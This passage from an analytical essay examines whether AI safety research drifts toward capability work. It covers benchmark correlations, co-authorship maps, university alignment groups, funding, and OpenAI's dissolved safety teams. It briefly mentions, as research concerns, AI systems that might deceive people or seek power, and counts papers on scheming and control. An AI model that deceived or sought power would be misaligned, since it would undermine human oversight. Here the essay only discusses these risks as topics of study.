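High correlations can also arise by chance when few models are tested. With five models, two random rankings reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered the small-sample problem with benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools. One measure was the share of harmless activity records that a model correctly judged to be harmless. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.85 in their first nine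 models but 0.16 in 20. The result again depended on the metric, since correlations for two other measures from the same benchmark stayed above 0.7.

Their results also suggest that safety is at least partly separate from capability. On a graduate science test, Amazon's Nova-Pro answered 47 percent of questions correctly and Mistral-Large answered 44 percent. But on a test of whether models refuse or fail to carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest, Nova-Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral-Large scored 0.24. The safety gap is probably due to differences in how their developers trained them.

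In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later dropped as unreliable or too easy. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, which partly supports Ren and colleagues. For example, the accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias test, tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias.

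But Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked models differently. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than covering the same concept did. A low correlation with capability may therefore mean that a benchmark measures something distinct about safety, or only that it uses an unusual format. Desai and colleagues add that safety may have several independent parts, in which case weak agreement between benchmarks would not be a fault.

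*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety also depends on users and circumstances. A more capable model may deserve a worse safety rating because it can help design a weapon, which an older model could not do.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. Ren and colleagues' method is poorly suited to this use, because they calculated correlations for benchmarks across dozens of models, whereas a grant usually pays for a technique. A better test would apply the technique to one model and record how much the model's safety and capability scores each change.

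Even that test would not show whether the grant was worthwhile, because a safety method that also raises capability can still be valuable. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can supervise them. OpenAI researchers proposed it as a safety method in 2018, and it also improved accuracy in classifying images. Rejecting debate for that reason would be a mistake if it lets people catch errors they would otherwise miss.

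*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70 percent disagreed with the view that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capability. These researchers are well informed, but many of them would have to change projects if they agreed with that view. It is more useful for a safety unit to ask whether capability researchers would have developed its method anyway, and how soon. If they would have done so within a few months, the unit has contributed little to safety, however good the method is.

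### Maps of safety and ethics research

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller mapped collaboration between AI safety, which they associate with control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which deals mainly with bias and other present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

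Roytburg and Miller classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety and those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their figures for each field imply that about 51 percent would have done so if authors had chosen partners at random.

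The gap is large, but the method probably exaggerates it. Authors get their labels from their papers, and two co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match even if neither cares which field the other works in. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by comparing the real network with one in which the labels were shuffled among authors. Shuffling removes this built-in similarity, which makes the real network look more divided. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had work in both fields.

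They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53 percent when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the network and would appear between almost any two groups in it.

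A second map, made with different methods, also found little contact between safety and ethics research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to judge how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. This partly reflects how specialised research papers are, since a paper on a new training method has little reason to discuss another field's priorities.

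Both maps compare safety with ethics, but the comparison between safety and capability work matters more for embedding. No published study seems to have measured co-authorship or changes of topic between safety units and the capability groups that house them. The closest work compares universities with companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that academic and industry authors of AI preprints write together at about a third to a half of the rate expected by chance. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that such joint papers at two large conferences did not differ significantly in content from other papers. These results are a reason not to assume that close collaboration always changes a researcher's topics, but neither study separates safety from capability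 work.

Researchers could use the same conference records to study safety units. They could list the papers by a unit's members and by its host's capability researchers for several years before and after the unit joined the host. It would suggest drift if the unit's topics moved towards the host's existing work, and influence if the host's topics moved towards the unit's earlier work. Counting joint papers alone would not distinguish the two, because a unit can collaborate heavily with its host in either case. The study would also need a comparison group of safety researchers without a capability host, since the whole field may have changed direction at the same time.

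### Selection without intention

Safety research can drift toward capability work even if no researcher changes her mind. Suppose two safety topics start with equal numbers of researchers, and only one produces results that help capability work. Its researchers find jobs and reviewers slightly more easily, so 80 percent keep their funding in each round, compared with 60 percent for the other topic. After five rounds, about 81 percent of the remaining researchers work on the topic that helps capability work. This can happen even if every funder and reviewer judges each application honestly and nobody favours capability work on purpose.

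The distribution of safety papers fits this argument. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Three topics made up 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models; red-teaming, which attacks models to find weaknesses; and alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about scheming by AI systems, controlling systems that may be untrustworthy, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

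The imbalance may reflect selection for usefulness to the host, since alignment training directly improves products and interpretability may help developers understand and improve their models. It may also reflect the sample, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a good deal of work on catastrophic risk appears. Conference reviewers may also select for topics with quick automated tests, whether or not the results help capability. Such tests appeared in 94 percent of the safety papers.

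Comparing companies with universities provides a further check, since companies should feel commercial incentives more strongly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and research on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to business incentives. However, only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of real use, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. One would expect a bigger difference if commercial pressure were the main cause of this neglect. The universities may have neglected these areas partly because they lack access to data about how people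 use the models.

Defenders of shared methods reply that this selection is how safety work gets adopted. An *alignment tax* is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer, and competition discourages developers from accepting it. A technique with a negative tax improves performance as well as safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues, in a reply to readers, that even greedy companies would have to adopt such a technique. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes a similar case by analogy with solar power, which became much cheaper after sustained investment. It also lists ten techniques that it says improve both safety and performance.

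The reply is persuasive about adoption. Even a good safety method protects nobody if no developer uses it, and a researcher who knows the host's systems is more likely to invent one that fits them. But the argument is strongest for methods that the host would want for its own reasons, and those are the methods for which a safety unit is least necessary. It does not apply to measures that make a product slower or delay its release.

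Adoption can also have a downside. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner, because developers can do more with a system that reliably does what they want. "Almost always" is a strong claim, and any single paper may have a tiny effect. But a unit that counts every adopted technique as a success should also ask whether the technique gave its host a reason to move faster.

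### Decisions that leave no paper

Publication records could help with two of the four tests. Acknowledgements often show who paid for a unit's work, and a search of its papers could find criticism that names the host. Neither check requires anyone inside the laboratory to cooperate.

But none of these measures captures a host's decisions. If an alignment researcher persuades her laboratory to drop a project, the project produces no paper. If she persuades it to delay a release by four months, the model's benchmark scores may not change. She may also look less productive than a colleague whose technique went into the product, because she spent her time arguing in meetings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that a systematic study of the institutions and incentives behind the divide between safety and ethics would need anthropological and sociological fieldwork. A study of the relationship between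 a safety unit and its host would need it too.

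## Observation of alignment groups in universities and safety teams in companies

Nobody seems to have done fieldwork inside a university alignment group. Outsiders must rely on the groups' own web pages, grant notices and members' later jobs. These sources show fairly well who funds the groups and who works where, but not what happens when an alignment researcher objects to a colleague's project. Disputes at companies become public more often because departing staff sometimes explain why they left.

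### Groups at New York University, Berkeley and MIT

Sam Bowman, who studies language models, started New York University's Alignment Research Group in 2022 with about a dozen researchers. In his founding post on the NYU website, he argued that another decade or so of progress at the same rate could produce systems with human-like skill in language, reasoning and planning, and that such systems might deceive people or seek power. He wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments", and he wanted this label to signal that the group's members would choose research that addressed these risks.

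An alignment group that is only a label is poorly placed to influence anyone, because it gives its members no formal say over a colleague's project. SynBERC's human practices unit, by contrast, had a budget and an official place in the centre. But such a group is also hard to abolish, since its members hold their posts in existing departments.

The NYU Alignment Research Group overlaps and works closely with the university's machine learning groups, according to its home page. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, Bowman described his focus as benchmarks, data collection, human feedback and the analysis of models, rather than model design. But capability researchers need benchmarks too, and the two that Bowman lists on an older page measure models' ability to understand long texts. He also reports funding from the NSF, Google and Open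 Philanthropy (a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving) for data collection.

It is not clear who runs the group now. NYU (2026) lists Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as its leaders. But Bowman's website says that he led it from 2022 to 2024 and is on long-term leave, working on safety at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He leads a research group there on alignment and AI welfare, according to *Sam Bowman*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. He was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he wrote the founding post. He had tenure at NYU, so job security cannot explain the move.

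Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016).

Some professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) also do capability research. CHAI's *Our People* lists Pieter Abbeel, a pioneer of training robots by trial and error, and Anca Dragan, who helped found the Berkeley AI Research lab and sits on its steering committee. CHAI's executive director is also that lab's head of strategic outreach. This overlap makes influence hard even to define. If Abbeel dropped a robotics project after a conversation at CHAI, he and the person who raised the concern might both belong to the safety unit and its host.

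The same page lists 22 former members. Seven work at Google, OpenAI or Meta, including three listed in safety or alignment teams. Five are professors, and five work at non-profit safety organisations. The other five include two doctoral students and the head of a company. These numbers are rough because some entries are out of date and the list may be selective, but a Berkeley student seems to have a realistic prospect of working for a company whose products the centre studies.

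One of the five professors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, which is part of a larger group on embodied intelligence. His university page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, lists research on the internals of models, learning from human feedback and the social structures needed to oversee AI. This work looks more separate from capability research than the mixture at Berkeley, although better learning from human feedback also improves products.

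Several charities support the MIT group or its members. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Algorithmic Alignment Group* records a $30,000 grant over three years, following earlier support. The money goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which also employs Russell's assistant at CHAI. Hadfield-Menell became an early career fellow of a Schmidt Sciences programme in 2022, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

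His doctoral student Stephen Casper had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). Casper also did a residency at the British government's AI Security Institute and is now an assistant professor at Harvard, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. A student with outside funding has less to fear from a supervisor who dislikes his conclusions, but he still needs the supervisor's recommendation when he applies for jobs.

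The Algorithmic Alignment Group can publish criticism of industry. Its *Research* page lists a 2025 paper on how companies' choices shape the abuse of deepfake videos. According to Selznick's argument about remote enemies, criticising a neighbouring laboratory would take more courage.

No public record seems to show that any of the three groups changed what its host worked on. This is weak evidence that they had no influence, because professors have little reason to announce that a colleague talked them out of a project. Still, these departments have no known equivalent of the genome project's change of DNA donors in 1996.

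### Money, models and jobs

Governments, charities and AI companies now fund alignment research together. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies and charities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers can also receive computing power, credits for using AI models, and advice from the institute's alignment team.

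Pooling the money probably protects researchers somewhat, because a scholar who criticises OpenAI offends one backer among many. But the project also offers investment from private funders for commercial alignment products. A scholar who concludes that a company should delay its product has little to sell to those investors, which may add to the drift towards work that companies find useful.

The funding is also short-term. The UK institute considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is paying for four of the projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A doctorate takes much longer. An alignment group has to keep finding new sponsors, whereas the genome project's ethics scholars had a minimum budget fixed by law.

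One of the four Canadian projects will use simulated particle physics data to study how AI systems learn, generalise and improve as they grow. The results could help researchers predict dangerous behaviour, but they could also help anyone who wants to train a larger model.

Direct gifts from companies can be small. In July 2026, NYU's group joined a Microsoft alliance of outside researchers and received $25,000 with no restrictions on its use. Microsoft gained no formal control, and the sum is too small for a group of that size to depend on. If the group lost the money, it could probably find another donor.

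Access to models would be harder to replace. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves or let outsiders use them only through a paid service. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. According to the article, access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

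In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic studies trail the best available ones. They found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models, and for 12,668 of these they compared the tested model with the most capable public model at the time of testing. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many measures of ability and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

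The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers did not give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit covered fields such as medicine, law and education rather than alignment, and it did not test why researchers used weaker models. Cost and limited access are plausible reasons, but some researchers may have kept using a familiar model.

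A similar lag would be a serious problem for alignment research. Bowman explained in 2022 that deception and power-seeking tend to require a model that understands its own situation and the people who operate it. Models at the time lacked this understanding, which made the risks harder to study. A university group with an older model might therefore correctly report that it does not deceive, even though the newest model does. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that funders provide access to models, which would help, but the companies would still decide which models to offer.

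Finally, students depend on companies for jobs. According to Transformer, an average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who hopes to apply to OpenAI in two years has a reason to be careful about what he publishes on it now, even if nobody threatens him. His supervisor's tenure does not protect him from this pressure.

### Research that technical departments undervalue

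A safety researcher also has to meet her department's standards for good research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human participants. Such studies can show, for example, whether people come to rely too much on a chatbot, which is hard to learn by testing the chatbot alone.

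Researchers in every discipline valued human studies more than they practised them. Technical researchers favoured them less than did researchers who study technology and society together, and also collaborated least with other disciplines. The main obstacles were lack of time and lack of funding, which respondents rated at 2.6 and 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated damage to their careers at 0.9. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI, but could not run it after losing a grant.

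Some of the reluctance to run human studies is reasonable. Interviewees complained of badly controlled experiments, and companies update their models faster than researchers can repeat a study with people. But a few junior researchers described pressure that had little to do with method. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

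The most revealing case of embedding is a doctoral student whose adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The student had failed to persuade him and planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, the reverse of safetywashing. The adviser has not suppressed the safety work, but he does not seem to know he is hosting it, so it can hardly influence his plans.

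These are individual accounts. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and they acknowledge that people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research.

### Whether to join capability groups

Bowman thought safety researchers should be willing to join AI companies. In the founding post he recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to job seekers, while conceding that some of the places he recommended were plausibly doing some of the field's most dangerous work. He argued that if they were hiring for safety, it was worth making sure they succeeded. He also thought alignment methods had to reach every group that could plausibly build very powerful AI, and an employee is well placed to get a method adopted.

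How much a safety researcher adds by joining a company depends on who would otherwise take the job. She adds very little if the company would hire someone equally good, but may add a lot if it would leave the post empty, though her presence would then also help the company look responsible. Transformer makes this objection to company safety work in general, arguing that company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present their own safety research as a reason to build the technology before someone worse does.

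Researchers who join may also lose control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. He said their comments were mostly about appearances rather than accuracy, and that the review affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. This is one anonymous account. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that staying insulated had since become harder.

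Other researchers work outside both companies and universities, at non-profit organisations such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. They can move quickly and choose their own questions, but Transformer argues that this arrangement makes them insular. The same few donors fund much of the work, and Coefficient Giving alone has given the field more than $205 million since January 2024. Researchers often share offices and friends with the people whose work they should be checking, and many publish on their own forums instead of submitting papers to reviewers they do not know. Transformer's criticism is more credible because the magazine belongs to the same circle, with Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

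When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Language processing specialists complain that newcomers from the safety field rediscover existing methods. In partial defence of the researchers, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

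A small study supports the worry that alignment research gets little independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports that none of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent. The result also does not show that separation causes the lack of checking, since the sample was not limited to independent organisations.

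University groups avoid some of this insularity because their members have to persuade colleagues who do not share their fears. That used to be very difficult, since most academics, according to Krueger, dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. This popularity should make it easier to find critics outside the safety community, though it may also attract students who mainly want a job at a company.

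Whether a safety researcher should join a company probably depends on the work she wants to do. She has good reason to join if she wants to change how the company trains its models, because she needs its models and engineers, but good reason to stay outside if she wants to argue that the company should stop training models.

### Safety teams at OpenAI

Safety teams in companies are even more embedded than alignment groups in universities, because the company pays their salaries, provides their models and manages them. OpenAI has repeatedly created such teams and then dissolved them.

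In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. This promise resembled the genome project's set-aside, but no law enforced it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

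Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and promised to do it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Leike soon moved to Anthropic. He had an interest in defending his record, but Altman's reply did not dispute the complaint about computing power.

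OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team later in 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think this view was controversial among OpenAI's leaders, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

OpenAI's mission alignment team is a less clear case. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, treated this as the loss of a safety team and quoted the company's description of its aim as AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI replied that the team was "a support function" that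 helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, a spokesperson also called the change a routine reorganisation and said the members would do similar work elsewhere.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a team of seven whose purpose was to promote the company's mission. The end of this team is therefore much weaker evidence about technical safety work than the end of Superalignment. But if the team only explained the mission, OpenAI should not have described the team's work in terms that made outsiders think it kept the models safe.

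In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The source is an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), so the details need confirmation from the company or its staff.

OpenAI usually explains such changes by saying that the work continues in other teams. This could be a good reason, since the move may bring safety researchers closer to the engineers' decisions. But a researcher who moves reports to a manager whose main job may be to release a product, and she no longer has a team leader who can take her objection to the chief executive. Outsiders could judge better if the company disclosed what each person did before and after the change, but it did not disclose the new assignments for the Mission Alignment team.

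### Auditors and resident evaluators

Governments could make safety teams harder to dissolve by requiring companies to have them. The United States has chosen voluntary commitments instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed with President Trump on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

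On 3 December, six tech companies accepted deadlines for monitoring the safety of their models. By 31 December, each must form an internal team to do this and hire an outside auditor to do the same. They face no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews at board level are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

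The companies have not yet settled what the teams will monitor. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but these are not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. A company could choose areas where its models already do well.

The commitment has the same weakness as the NSF's condition at SynBERC. A company could dissolve one team, name another and still meet the commitment. The auditor adds an outside opinion, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Publishing the findings would help, as would requiring the company to give public reasons for dismissing an auditor.

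Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, require risk assessments and outside tests, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

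A resident evaluator would have the same access as the scholars in the Arizona State placements, and with legal authority she could do more than ask questions. If the government pays her and she can report to it directly, the company cannot end her job for an unwelcome finding. But if she hopes to work for the company afterwards, she has the same reason to be careful as a doctoral student. Evaluators could reduce that pressure by agreeing not to work for the company for a year or two after they leave.

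### How universities differ from companies

Universities protect senior critics better, while companies give safety researchers better access to the technology.

| | University alignment group | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | Tenure protects senior professors, but students and research staff depend on grants and supervisors | Managers can reassign staff or dissolve the team |
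| Publication | Researchers normally publish without their host's permission | The company can review papers and block them |
| Models and computing | Mostly public models, with some donated credits and computing power | Often the newest models, though access varies among staff |
| Careers | Students need references from their department and often look to companies for work | Senior staff can move to a competitor, as Leike did |

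No university or company in these cases is known to have given up something it wanted because its safety unit objected. Company staff may have won such arguments in private, and publication rules would make it hard for them to tell anyone.

Professors mostly control their own research, although funders influence what they can afford to study. In companies, managers control the safety teams' budgets and staff. OpenAI promised its safety team computing power but still faced a complaint that the team did not have enough.

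University groups publish criticism of the industry, but there is no well-known example of one that publicly criticised its own department. The strongest public criticism of OpenAI came from people who were leaving it.

The clearest open disagreement was at OpenAI, where the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned and the company dissolved the team within days. No comparable dispute has become public at NYU, Berkeley or MIT. One reason may be that a professor seldom needs a colleague's consent to start a project, so an alignment researcher who objects has no formal decision to contest.
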